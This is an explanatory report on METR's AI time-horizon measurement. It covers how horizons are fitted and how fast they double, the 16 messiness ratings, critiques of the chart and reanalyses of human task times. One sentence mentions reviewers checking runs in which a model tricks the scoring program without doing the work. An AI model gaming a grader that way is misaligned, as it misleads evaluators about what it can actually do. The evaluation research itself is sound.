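# AI time horizons and messy tasks: how far benchmark trends carry over to real work

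## What a time horizon measures, and how benchmark tasks differ from ordinary work

A time horizon measures an AI model's ability in human working time. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the measurement in March 2025. Its widely shared chart plots the time horizons of leading models against their release dates and shows exponential growth, from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to roughly a working week for the best models of late 2026.

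The tasks behind that chart are tidy. Each comes with full instructions, and a computer program decides whether the model has succeeded. Much paid work is messier because the goal is vague, facts are missing, or people disagree about whether the result is good. Anyone who uses the chart to forecast what AI will do in offices or laboratories has to judge how far it carries over to such work. Time horizons on messy tasks might be shorter by a constant factor but grow just as fast (a level difference). They might instead grow more slowly (a trend difference), whether or not they are also shorter today, and the gap would then widen every year.

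### How METR arrives at the number

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks from three collections. The 97 tasks from HCAST cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take people from one minute to 30 hours. The seven from RE-Bench are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, which are single steps that take one to 30 seconds, so that it could also measure old and weak models. In one of the shortest tasks, a model has to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names. In a nine-minute task, it has to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular-dynamics simulation, and in an eight-hour task, it has to write custom GPU code that makes a trading simulator 30 times faster.

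METR measures how long each task takes by paying skilled people, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt it. Most are contractors with about five years of relevant experience. They work in the same computing environment as the AI models, with screen and audio recording to prevent cheating, and earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. The 2025 paper uses more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, a kind of average that keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. METR's researchers estimated the time for tasks that had no human attempt, including 21 of the HCAST tasks. For RE-Bench, every baseliner instead gets eight hours, and their average score becomes the pass mark.

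A model on its own only produces text, so to test one, METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and see the results, and calls the combination an agent. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on every task. METR now makes six runs per task, according to its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and human reviewers check suspicious runs to see whether the model tricked the scoring program without doing the work. METR counts every run as a success or a failure.

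The last step fits a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the task's human time, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit estimates h and β. When a task's human time equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Similar tasks get less weight in the fit, so that a large family of them doesn't dominate the result. The approach borrows from the psychology of testing, where examiners commonly estimate a question's difficulty from people's answers. METR instead sets the difficulty beforehand as the logarithm of human time, which lets it report ability in hours rather than on an abstract scale.

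METR plots the logarithm of each model's time horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). They were more confident in this rate than in any one model's horizon. If the suite contains tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon will be too long by a similar factor, but the doubling time will hardly change. A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It found that varying the treatment of human times changed doubling times by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

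In January 2026 METR enlarged its task suite. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes 228 tasks, after 73 additions and 15 removals, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. With newer models included, the old and new suites both gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019. For models released since 2023, however, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one, and for models released since 2024 it fell to 89. Some of that speed came from the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the measured horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR attributed the change in trend to new tasks with a slightly different spread of difficulty. All of these tasks were tidy, and if swapping some tidy tasks for others can shift the measured pace by a fifth, there is no strong reason to expect the same pace on work that differs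 far more.

Meanwhile, the best models were exceeding the range that METR's tasks could measure. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, declined to take the figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few long tasks, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest. By May METR had added a notice to its measurements page that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to what the model could do. More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200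 hours of their time and easily cost more than a million dollars.

METR published its next update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence on public models' skills that are relevant to speeding up AI research. The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the headline figures from The Information: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold if they doubled every seven months.

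Both Newsroom America and Faisal describe the original chart as showing a doubling every four months. That is close to METR's rate for models since 2023, but the doubling time in the original paper, which covers the years from 2019, was seven months. The time horizon of one week deserves more caution than the doubling rate, because the times humans need for the very long tasks are largely estimates.

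### What a one-week time horizon does and does not mean

A time horizon of a week refers to tasks that would take a person a week, not to a week of unattended running by an AI agent. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because many people could share them out. The long tasks that METR has in mind have steps that depend on each other, as in debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

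The 50% success rate is also an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. On a particular two-hour job, the model will therefore most likely either succeed consistently or fail consistently, and a user can't tell which from the job's length.

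A time horizon also does not measure the share of an occupation that a model could take over. Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The human baseliners are also newcomers to the work. They lack what Kwa and colleagues call context, which is knowledge of a project that experienced employees have but that neither the task description nor an outside expert could supply. In a small trial on METR's own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A week of a baseliner's time may therefore correspond to a day or less of an experienced employee's.

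Few employers would accept an assistant who fails half the time, so METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, the task length at which the fitted curve predicts an 80% success rate. In the 2025 paper, these horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones and doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. GPT-5 is typical, with horizons of two hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

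The formula allows a calculation for stricter standards too. A little algebra turns it into a statement about odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Suppose that a model has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, one working week, and that its 80% horizon is a fifth of that. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so 5^β must equal 4, which gives β = ln 4 / ln 5 ≈ 0.86. The same β then fixes every other row:

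| Required success rate | Odds of success | 50% horizon divided by | Longest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 | 40 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 5 | 8 hours |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | about 31 | about 1.3 hours |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | about 207 | about 12 minutes |

By this calculation, a model that completes week-long projects half the time would succeed 99% of the time only on jobs of about 12 minutes or less. If h doubles and β stays the same, every length in the last column also doubles.

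The bottom rows are extrapolations, and METR does not publish horizons at those levels. Kwa and colleagues explain that measuring them would require a very large set of tasks with almost no errors in it. If the scoring program is broken in two short tasks out of a hundred, no model can score above 98% on that set, so a 99% horizon does not exist. Errors in the human times also make the curve look flatter than it is. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) concludes that this probably lowers the 80% horizons and raises the most capable models' 50% horizons. The 12-minute figure is also weak because Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that, for tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, length makes little difference to how hard they are for AI. The table is best read as an illustration of how quickly task length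 shrinks as the required reliability rises. The rows below the 80% row would be of little use as measurements of any real model.

### The same job in a benchmark and in an office

One task in METR's suite, with a human time of 56 minutes, is to write a short program that converts data files from one format into another. The instructions do not list the conversion rules, so the agent has to infer them from example files that come with the task. This takes some thought, but the agent is given everything it needs. When it submits its program, another program scores the result.

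Now suppose a company is replacing its customer database, and a manager asks someone in billing to move the old records into the new system before the month-end invoices go out. This is essentially the same job of converting data from one format to another. Appendix B.2 of the paper by Kwa and colleagues lists five systematic differences between METR's tasks and real ones, and all five apply here.

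The first item on the list is automatic scoring. Because code scores the answer, the task writer must decide in advance what form it takes and what counts as correct. This leaves less room for open-ended solutions and less need for what the paper calls "sensible value judgments". In the billing department, nobody has a correct copy of the converted records, so the employee learns how well the conversion went from whether customers complain.

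METR's tasks also involve no other agents, human or artificial. The employee has to deal with a sales team that wants its notes kept, an accountant who wants them deleted, and a supplier whose support desk takes two days to answer. Few of METR's longer tasks, and none of the very short ones, require careful use of a limited resource. The employee, by contrast, might be allowed only one trial import by the supplier of the new database before the real one.

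Mistakes have few consequences in the suite. An agent whose program crashes can usually correct it and run it again. METR had a practical reason for this, because human baselines are more expensive to collect when a single mistake can ruin an attempt. A faulty import at the company may send wrong bills to two thousand people, and those bills can't be recalled. Finally, the environment in the suite does not change while the agent works, whereas clerks at the company keep editing the old records during the conversion.

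Kwa and colleagues note further differences from ordinary work. None of the tasks requires a mouse, few require very high reliability, and the collection leans heavily towards software and machine learning. METR also made sure that a person had completed every task at least once from the instructions given, so an agent never faces an impossible request. The billing employee might face one, because the old database may not contain a field that the new one requires, and part of the job is to notice this and tell the manager.

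Most of these features exist for good reasons. Self-contained instructions give the baseliner and the model the same information, and automatic scoring makes it practical to evaluate a model on roughly a thousand runs, more than a panel of human graders could read in a few days. METR also wrote most of the HCAST tasks to be realistic and did not pick them for being hard for AI. The tasks vary in how tidy they are, so METR has rated its own on 16 "messiness factors". But ordinary work lacks most of the features that make the measurement practical and repeatable, and Kwa and colleagues write that the differences cast doubt on whether the rapid gains will generalise.

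### Ambiguity, missing information and the need for judgement

"Messy" is an imprecise word. Much of the difficulty in office work comes from three things that people tend to treat as one, although they have different causes and solutions.

A task is ambiguous when its instructions allow more than one reading and the readings call for different work. "The old records" might or might not include accounts that closed ten years ago. Asking the manager takes only a few minutes, but a worker who guesses wrong can do the whole job without error and still produce the wrong result. Kwa and colleagues describe a small case from their own runs, in which a task asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972. GPT-4o considered only buildings completed in that year, while a later model, o1-preview, took the question in its ordinary sense and included everything built up to then. Common sense was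 enough to choose the right reading in that case, but both readings of the billing department's instructions are reasonable, so the worker usually needs to ask.

Information is missing when the goal is clear but the worker lacks a fact that the job depends on. For example, some customers in the old database have the status code 7, which no manual explains. The answer exists, but it may be in an old email or known only to a colleague who has moved to another department. The worker has to realise that something is missing and then find it. Early agents were poor at this even when the fact was easy to find. Kwa and colleagues watched them guess at the commands of an unfamiliar programming interface while a document that explained it sat in the same environment, and most turned to the document only after an error message. Context, in METR's sense, consists largely of such facts. An established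 employee already knows what code 7 means and may not remember learning it.

A task needs judgement when the goal is clear and the facts are known, but no rule settles what to do. Suppose four hundred of the records look like duplicates. If the employee merges them, some customers will lose part of their payment history, but if they are left alone, other customers will get two bills. Someone has to decide which error is worse and how much checking is worth the time before the invoices go out, and two competent people could decide differently. In the June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR saw the model make poor choices on an open-ended AI research task about which measures of success to concentrate on and which information to put first. Judgement was again the weak point in November, when AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

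One job can easily contain all three, as the billing department's does, and a model may handle one well and another badly. They also differ in how easily a benchmark can include them. A task's author can make the instructions vague, privately decide which reading is right, and let the agent question a simulated manager. The author can also take a fact out of the instructions and hide it in a folder. In both cases a program can still do the scoring, because the author knows the correct answer. Judgement is harder to include, because scoring it by program would require the author to write down beforehand the criteria that the worker is supposed to supply, and the task would then no longer call for much judgement.

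The same obstacle makes training harder. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer at once. Newsroom America notes that the method works less well when nobody can define success precisely or when the result takes a long time to judge, as with the choice of a new research direction. This is some reason to suspect that models improve more slowly, as well as perform worse, on work that needs judgement. The argument is weaker for ambiguity and missing information, since developers can build automatically checked training tasks that contain both.

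## Messiness ratings of METR's own tasks

METR's tasks are tidy by the standards of office work, but some are messier than others. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks for messiness and found that models did worse on the messier ones than task length would predict. But models improved about as quickly on messier tasks as on tidier ones.

The idea for the ratings came from watching agents work. Two of the tasks that were hardest for models relative to task length required them to work out a hidden function while limiting how often they probed it. Agents generally had trouble telling whether an answer was right unless they could run something like a software test. They also tended to guess before looking things up. When a task involved a file in an unknown text encoding, even the best models tried one encoding after another and never ran the standard command that would have identified it. Of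 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1, half ended because the agent gave up early, often by submitting an answer before it had looked at all the relevant material.

### The 16 factors

Kwa and colleagues wrote 16 yes-or-no questions to ask of each task. Each question is about a feature that they expected both to make real work harder than METR's tasks and to affect how well AI performs. A task's messiness score is the number of "yes" answers.

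The questions fall roughly into five groups. Some concern the consequences of mistakes. A task gets a point, for instance, if the agent has a limited number of guesses and each one counts against its score. Others concern environments that are hard to understand. In the paper's example, an agent is speeding up a network of computers that occasionally slows down or fails for reasons the instructions don't mention. After each change, the agent can't easily tell whether it caused a new failure.

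The next group of questions covers unclear standards of success. For example, the instructions might ask for a good small language model and state the accuracy it must reach. An agent could meet that target with a model that takes a minute to produce a single word, which is too slow to be useful. The task gets a point if the scoring accounts for such unstated requirements. Other questions cover realism and unfamiliarity, such as whether the agent has to investigate a system it has never seen. The last two cover changes the agent makes to itself, such as writing training data that would make it more capable across a wide range of tasks.

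The table lists all 16 questions in plain words, with answers for METR's 56-minute file-conversion task and the billing department's move to a new customer database. The answers are only illustrative because they are based on short descriptions of the two jobs, and METR's raters may have scored the file-conversion task differently.

| Group | Question | File conversion | Billing job |
|---|---|---|---|
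| Costly mistakes | Does success depend on a limited resource? | No | Yes |
| | Is it hard to get back to the starting state? | No | Yes |
| | Could an early mistake lower the result for good? | No | Yes |
| | Will an opponent exploit weak work? | No | No |
| Hard-to-follow surroundings | Does the environment change by itself? | No | Yes |
| | Does the job need real-time coordination? | No | Arguable |
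| | Is it hard to tell which effects the worker caused? | No | Yes |
| Unclear success | Is the scoring not fully automatic? | No | Yes |
| | Could work meet the stated conditions and still be useless? | No | Yes |
| | Is important information about the scoring hidden? | Arguable | Yes |
| | Does the worker lack a ready way to check the answer? | No | Yes |
| Realism and unfamiliarity | Is it a real job that nobody has simplified? | Yes | Yes |
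| | Must the worker find out facts it couldn't know beforehand? | Yes | Yes |
| | Does an unusual constraint make the job much harder? | No | No |
| Changes to the worker | Must the worker modify itself or build itself a tool? | No | No |
| | Must the worker improve its own general ability? | No | No |
| **Messiness score** | | **2 or 3** | **11 or 12** |

The file-conversion task gets one point for resembling a complete real job and another because the agent has to discover the conversion rules. A third point is arguable because the instructions leave out the rules the program will use to score the answer, although the agent can work out most of them from the example files. The billing job's exact score depends on whether working around clerks who keep editing the records counts as real-time coordination.

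Scoring the billing job by hand also shows a weakness in the method. The employee has only one trial import, which alone adds three points: for a limited resource, no easy way to start over, and the chance of an early mistake that can't be undone. The vague instruction to move "the old records" adds one point at most, although misreading it could ruin the whole job. A simple sum treats the factors as separate and equally important, but they overlap and some matter more than others.

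Two contractors and one METR researcher rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, about 104 in all, but not the 66 single-step tasks. Appendix H.6 gives no measure of how often the three agreed, although several questions require a lot of judgement. For example, raters had to estimate whether a fairly weak worker with the right background would have more than a 20% chance of making an irreversible mistake in the first half of the job. Elsewhere in the paper, contractors graded software changes, and their scores correlated at only 50 to 60%, compared with 88 to 91% for the software's maintainers. Similar noise in the messiness ratings would hide part of any real effect.

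The average messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the paper. The file-conversion task is therefore fairly typical of the suite, while the research paper and the billing job would score higher than any task in it.

Some of the factors can hardly have varied, because every task in the suite is scored automatically and involves no other agents. We can therefore learn little from the ratings about work that depends on colleagues or on a person's opinion of the result.

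### Lower success on messier tasks

Longer tasks are harder for models, and in METR's suite they also tend to be messier, so a comparison of raw success rates would mix the two effects. Kwa and colleagues separated them in two steps. They used each model's fitted curve to predict its success rate on a task from human time alone, and then measured how far the actual result departed from the prediction:

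excess success = (observed rate − predicted rate) / predicted rate

If the curve predicts a success rate of 60% and the observed rate is 45%, excess success is (45 − 60) / 60 = −0.25. If messiness made no difference after accounting for task length, excess success would be unrelated to the messiness score.

On the HCAST tasks, the success rate relative to what task length predicts fell by 0.081 for each additional point of messiness. The messiness score accounts for about a quarter of the variation that task length leaves unexplained (R² = 0.251), which is a lot for a crude count of 16 features.

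Kwa and colleagues describe the slope as a drop of roughly 8.1% in the mean success rate per point of messiness. It isn't clear whether this means 8.1% of the predicted rate or 8.1 percentage points, because the paper gives the formula above in one place but defines excess success as the plain difference in a figure caption. For a model whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon (β ≈ 0.86), one point of messiness near a 50% success rate lowers its success rate about as much as making the task 20% longer on the first reading, or 45% longer on the second.

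On the blog emptysqua.re, a software engineer takes the result to mean that messiness hinders AI more than it hinders people. There is some logic to this, because if messiness slowed people down as much as it hurt models, the human times would already reflect it. But METR calculates those times only from successful attempts. It used 286 of about 460 attempts on HCAST tasks, excluding the rest mostly because they had failed. If people also fail more often on messy tasks, the human times don't reflect that, and the regression overstates how much more messiness hinders AI than it hinders people.

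The choice of factors probably exaggerates the effect too. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they picked features they thought models of the time handled badly, so the list is "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models". They expect adjustments based on the list to work less well for models released much earlier or later. The two-step method, however, tends to understate the effect. Its first step attributes as much as possible to length, and because longer tasks are also messier, that includes some of the effect of messiness. Fitting length and messiness together would have separated them better.

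The slope, whatever its true size, can't be extended to very messy work. Going from the average score of 3.2 to 9, the score of a relatively tidy research paper, would lower success by 47%, and going to 15, the score of the messiest papers, would lower it by 96%. If these are percentage points, a model expected to succeed half the time would have a success rate below zero on the messiest papers. The relationship must stop being linear somewhere above a score of 8, but METR has no tasks in that range, so its data can't show how the relationship changes.

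### Similar improvement over time

To compare rates of improvement, Kwa and colleagues divided the rated tasks by length and messiness and plotted success rates against the models' release dates. The comparison is only useful for models from 2023 onwards, because earlier ones fail nearly every rated task. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the tidier tasks. Models succeeded less often on the messier tasks, but the researchers did not find a much slower trend or a plateau on them.

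This is evidence against the idea that models had stopped improving on tasks that were even a little messy. It is much weaker evidence that the two trends were equal, because the groups are small. The paper's results cover 12 models released since 2023. The number of tasks in each group is not in the paper's text, but an equal split of the 104 tasks among four groups would put 26 in each. The group of short, messy tasks is probably smaller, since very few short tasks have high messiness scores. That group is one of the two in the 40-point comparison.

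As a rough calculation of what groups of this size can detect, suppose each has 26 tasks and models go from failing to passing on 40% of them. The standard error is about 10 percentage points for each rise (the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / 26) and about 14 points for the difference between the two, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 27 points either way. Both groups could easily show a 40-point rise even if, over a much larger collection of similar tasks, success had risen by 50 points on the tidier ones and only 30 on the messier ones. The real uncertainty is greater because many of the tasks are variations on each other (the 97 HCAST tasks come from 46 families).

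Kwa and colleagues designed their checks to find large differences in trend. They write that the results do not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the tasks needed to automate software engineers' jobs.

Equal gains in percentage points also need not mean equal growth in time horizons. In a hypothetical example, two groups of tasks have the same length and the same β of 0.86, and success rises by 40 points on both. Under the fitted formula, a rise from 30% to 70% means that the horizon has grown about sevenfold, while a rise from 10% to 50% means that it has grown almost thirteenfold. Over the 28 months of data, those would be doubling times of about 10 months and 7.6 months. Success rates on METR's messier tasks do start lower, so horizons on them could even have grown faster than on the less messy ones.

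More tasks of the same kind would make the comparison more precise but would still leave out most messy work. No task in METR's suite scores above 8 for messiness, and the average is 3.2, so much of the messier half must be only mildly messy. The total score could also hide slow progress on one important factor. If models became much better at finding missing information but hardly any better at judging whether a result was useful, success on the messier half could still rise quickly, because a task can earn a messiness point for either.

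### Witkin's criticism and the reply

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR promoted the wrong chart. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He sees a strong case for making this the main result, because METR itself regards messier tasks as closer to real work. He adds that the benchmark would then have attracted far less attention. METR did not comment on his arguments before publication.

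Witkin has a point about presentation, because the famous chart doesn't show that models do worse on messier tasks. But the 30% figure is a poor measure of how much worse. The success rate for the messier half is low partly because that half contains more of the long tasks. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 points even in the messier group, so the best models in the paper must have reached at least 40% there. An average success rate also depends on how many short tasks METR included, and the time horizon is designed to remove that dependence. A separate time horizon for the messier tasks would have been a fairer headline than either chart, though it would still have overstated how well models would do in most jobs, which are messier than those tasks.

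Many people who defend the chart say that its trend matters more than its level. Readers of an earlier version of the essay told Witkin that an error shared by all of METR's human times would leave the trend intact. The same defence can be made against his point about messiness. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the post that announced the results, notes that a tenfold error in the horizons would change the arrival date of a given capability by only about two years. It cites the similar trends on messier and tidier tasks as support, but acknowledges that the trends on such subsets are noisier. Fox's guide for policymakers, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, likewise advises them to watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it.

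Witkin replies that the errors vary across tasks. By his count, almost two-thirds of the HCAST tasks in the suite carry some risk that the task or its solution was in models' training data, which would help them on some tasks and not on others. He also suspects that specialists would finish the long tasks much faster than METR's baseliners did, but would take about as long on the shortest ones. If so, METR overestimates the length of the longest tasks, and the true doubling time is longer than its estimate.

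Messiness could distort the trend in a similar way. A month-long project usually involves more people, more changes of plan and longer waits for feedback than an hour's work does. As models become able to attempt longer jobs, those jobs will also be messier, so the models' horizons will grow more slowly on real work than on benchmark tasks, even if each point of messiness reduces their performance no more than before. METR's suite captures some of this effect because its longer tasks are also messier, but none of its tasks scores above 8 for messiness. The argument that only the trend matters therefore can't be used to dismiss messiness, because it assumes that trends on messy and tidy work are alike, and METR's comparison is too small and its tasks too tidy to establish that.

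A commenter on the essay asked Witkin for concrete predictions about where the trend would fail to carry over, so that METR or another group could test them. For messiness, a natural prediction would be that the gap in success rates between messier and tidier tasks of the same length is wider for newer models than for older ones.

### No repeat on newer models

METR does not appear to have published repeat ratings, either with newer models or on the larger task suites it introduced in 2026. The most recent models in the original analysis, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, came out in April 2025. METR's measurements page still cites the 2025 paper for the finding that agents do worse on messier tasks. Horizons have since grown from under two hours to about a working week, and the paper warned that its adjustment would fit later models less well. The figure of 8.1% per point describes models from early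 2025 and may be far too high or too low for today's models.

In *47* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP recorded in September 2025, METR's David Rein, a co-author of the paper, described a more informative test. Researchers would set aside a group of tasks that differed systematically from the others, then check whether results on the rest predicted results on that group. METR had not done this, and Rein thought the messiness analysis was "maybe" an attempt at something similar. He said only "It seems like, kind of" about whether it had shown that factors besides task length explain what models can do. He expected METR to keep using time horizons, but probably with different weightings or multiples to reflect some of these factors.

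Any such multiple would need data from tasks that score well above the present limit of 8. Some of the open-ended tasks in METR's November 2026 suite may score that high, and rating them on the same 16 questions would cost far less than paying people to complete them.

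## How well human working time predicts what AI finds hard

METR's comparison of messier and tidier tasks holds length constant, measured in human working time. This works only if the human times are roughly right and tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Otherwise, errors in accounting for length can look like an effect of messiness, or hide a real one. Human times depend heavily on who does the work. They still predict AI success fairly well on METR's software tasks, but hardly at all for some other kinds of work.

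### Whose working time?

Kwa and colleagues ran a small test on real work from METR's own code. They picked five recent problems from an internal repository and split one in two because it contained two unrelated jobs, which made six. The repository's maintainers recorded how long each job took them, and the paper also gives outside contractors' times for four. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted all six. Nobody had selected the jobs to suit automatic scoring, and the maintainers graded each solution by hand, from 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite to 1 if they could use it unchanged.

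One job was to fix a chart-drawing step that stopped with a missing-file error. A maintainer did it in five minutes and a contractor in 81. Another was to correct the weighting in a statistical routine, which took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113. The contractor took about 5.5 times as long, which is the bottom of the paper's reported range of 5 to 18 times. That figure is probably too low, because the contractor's version still needed changes before METR could use it. On the other three jobs, contractors took at least 14 times as long as maintainers.

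The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and far worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The table shows the difference for the four jobs with both times. The predictions use METR's horizon formula, each model's horizon on METR's tasks, and the slope of 0.86 used earlier. The comparison is approximate because the last column gives average grades, which include partial credit.

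| Model | Time horizon | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 minutes | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 80% | 33% | 43% |

Average AI performance fits the contractors' times well, but performance on individual jobs does not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks in every run on one job and nothing on two others. The simplest job for the maintainers was adding comments to ten files, which took them less than five minutes. No model managed it in about 30 attempts.

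Contractors and models also struggled for different reasons. The contractors often had to look up unfamiliar tools and techniques in the code, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a working codebase. The close match is therefore partly luck and may not hold for newer models that handle context better or worse than a contractor does.

The test also shows that a messiness effect can appear or disappear depending on whose working time is used. Missing context is one thing that makes work messy. When task length is based on contractors' time, it includes the hours they spend acquiring context, and the models do about as well as expected. The same models fall roughly 40 percentage points short when the length is based on maintainers' time, which looks like a large penalty for messiness. To interpret a claim that AI does worse on messy work than its length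 predicts, one has to know whose time defines the length.

METR's benchmark tasks need little context by design, so the choice of whom to time matters less there, though it still matters somewhat. In 50 recordings that METR's staff watched, baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, which makes tasks look longer. METR's baseliners are also probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make tasks look shorter.

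### A trend that looks faster than it is

The doubling time stays correct if human times are wrong by the same factor on every task, but not if the error depends on task length. Kwa and colleagues' replication on SWE-bench Verified shows the effect. This benchmark consists of well-specified problems from large open-source projects such as Django and matplotlib. Software tests can check the fixes, though a fix that passes may not be good enough to use. Horizons on this benchmark doubled about every 70 days between late 2023 and the end of 2024, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks.

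The benchmark's human times are estimates. Annotators sorted the problems into four groups, from "less than 15 minutes" to "more than 4 hours", by estimating how long an engineer would take after already spending a few hours getting to know the code. METR assigned each group a single time, which was 3.9 minutes for the easiest. It then paid baseliners to attempt four of the easiest problems, and they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean of these times is 32.9 minutes, more than eight times the estimate. On two problems from the "1 to 4 hours" group, the baseliners' average of 132 minutes was close to the estimate of 120.

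Weak models solve mostly easy problems, so this error shrinks their horizons but barely changes those of strong models. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.6 minutes on METR's tasks but only 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. o1, released 13 months later, had a horizon of 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. Horizons grew about 4.6-fold on METR's tasks and 43-fold on SWE-bench Verified. If the GPT-4 figure on SWE-bench Verified is too low by the factor of eight and the o1 figure is about right, the 43-fold growth falls to roughly fivefold. This correction is crude and based on four problems, but it removes most of the reason to believe in a 70-day doubling time.

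### Converting human time into difficulty for AI

METR's formula treats each doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite. In their main statistical model, every AI has an ability α and every task has a difficulty θ:

log-odds of success = α − βθ

θ = f(log₂ T) + deviation

T is the task's human time. The function f, which is the same for all 26 AIs, converts human time into the average difficulty for AI of tasks of that length. The deviation is how much harder or easier a particular task is than average for its length. METR's formula in effect makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend but never slope downwards. Their curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes.

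The same multiple of human time therefore doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of human time adds 0.2 units of difficulty inside the flat stretch and one unit outside it, and that AI becomes able to handle one more unit every four months. A horizon would then take less than three months to grow from three minutes to 30, because those 3.3 doublings add only 0.66 units of difficulty. Growing from 30 minutes to five hours, also 3.3 doublings, would take more than 13 months, even though both increases have the same height on METR's chart.

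Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by predicting results on task families they had left out of the fitting. It was more accurate than a straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mostly from GPT-4's generation. Some of these models' corrected horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same success curves. The flat stretch therefore matters more for judging how fast AI improved in 2023 and 2024 than for estimating today's horizons.

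Part of the flatness may come from how METR times people. Kwa and colleagues found from recordings that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, the people being timed spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A 12-minute task may therefore involve little more real work than a four-minute one.

Tasks that take humans the same time still differ widely in how hard they are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian judge human time to be a good predictor across the whole suite, where it accounts for about half of the variation in difficulty. The rest could reflect other influences, such as a task's subject, its presence in training data or its messiness. If human time alone determined the chance of success and runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have ended in all successes or all failures. The actual figure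 was 83%, so something other than length often determines whether a given AI can do a given task. Messiness is one candidate, since METR's ratings of it accounted for a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained in the 2025 data.

The reanalysis can't show how much messiness matters. Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks represent real ones and that a single number, α, captures an AI's ability. If messy work depends on a separate ability, such as noticing that a fact is missing, α would not show how fast that ability is growing. Their results do support METR's chart as a measure of ability on the suite's own tasks, even in the range where its figures in minutes are misleading. After rescaling, their ability estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996).

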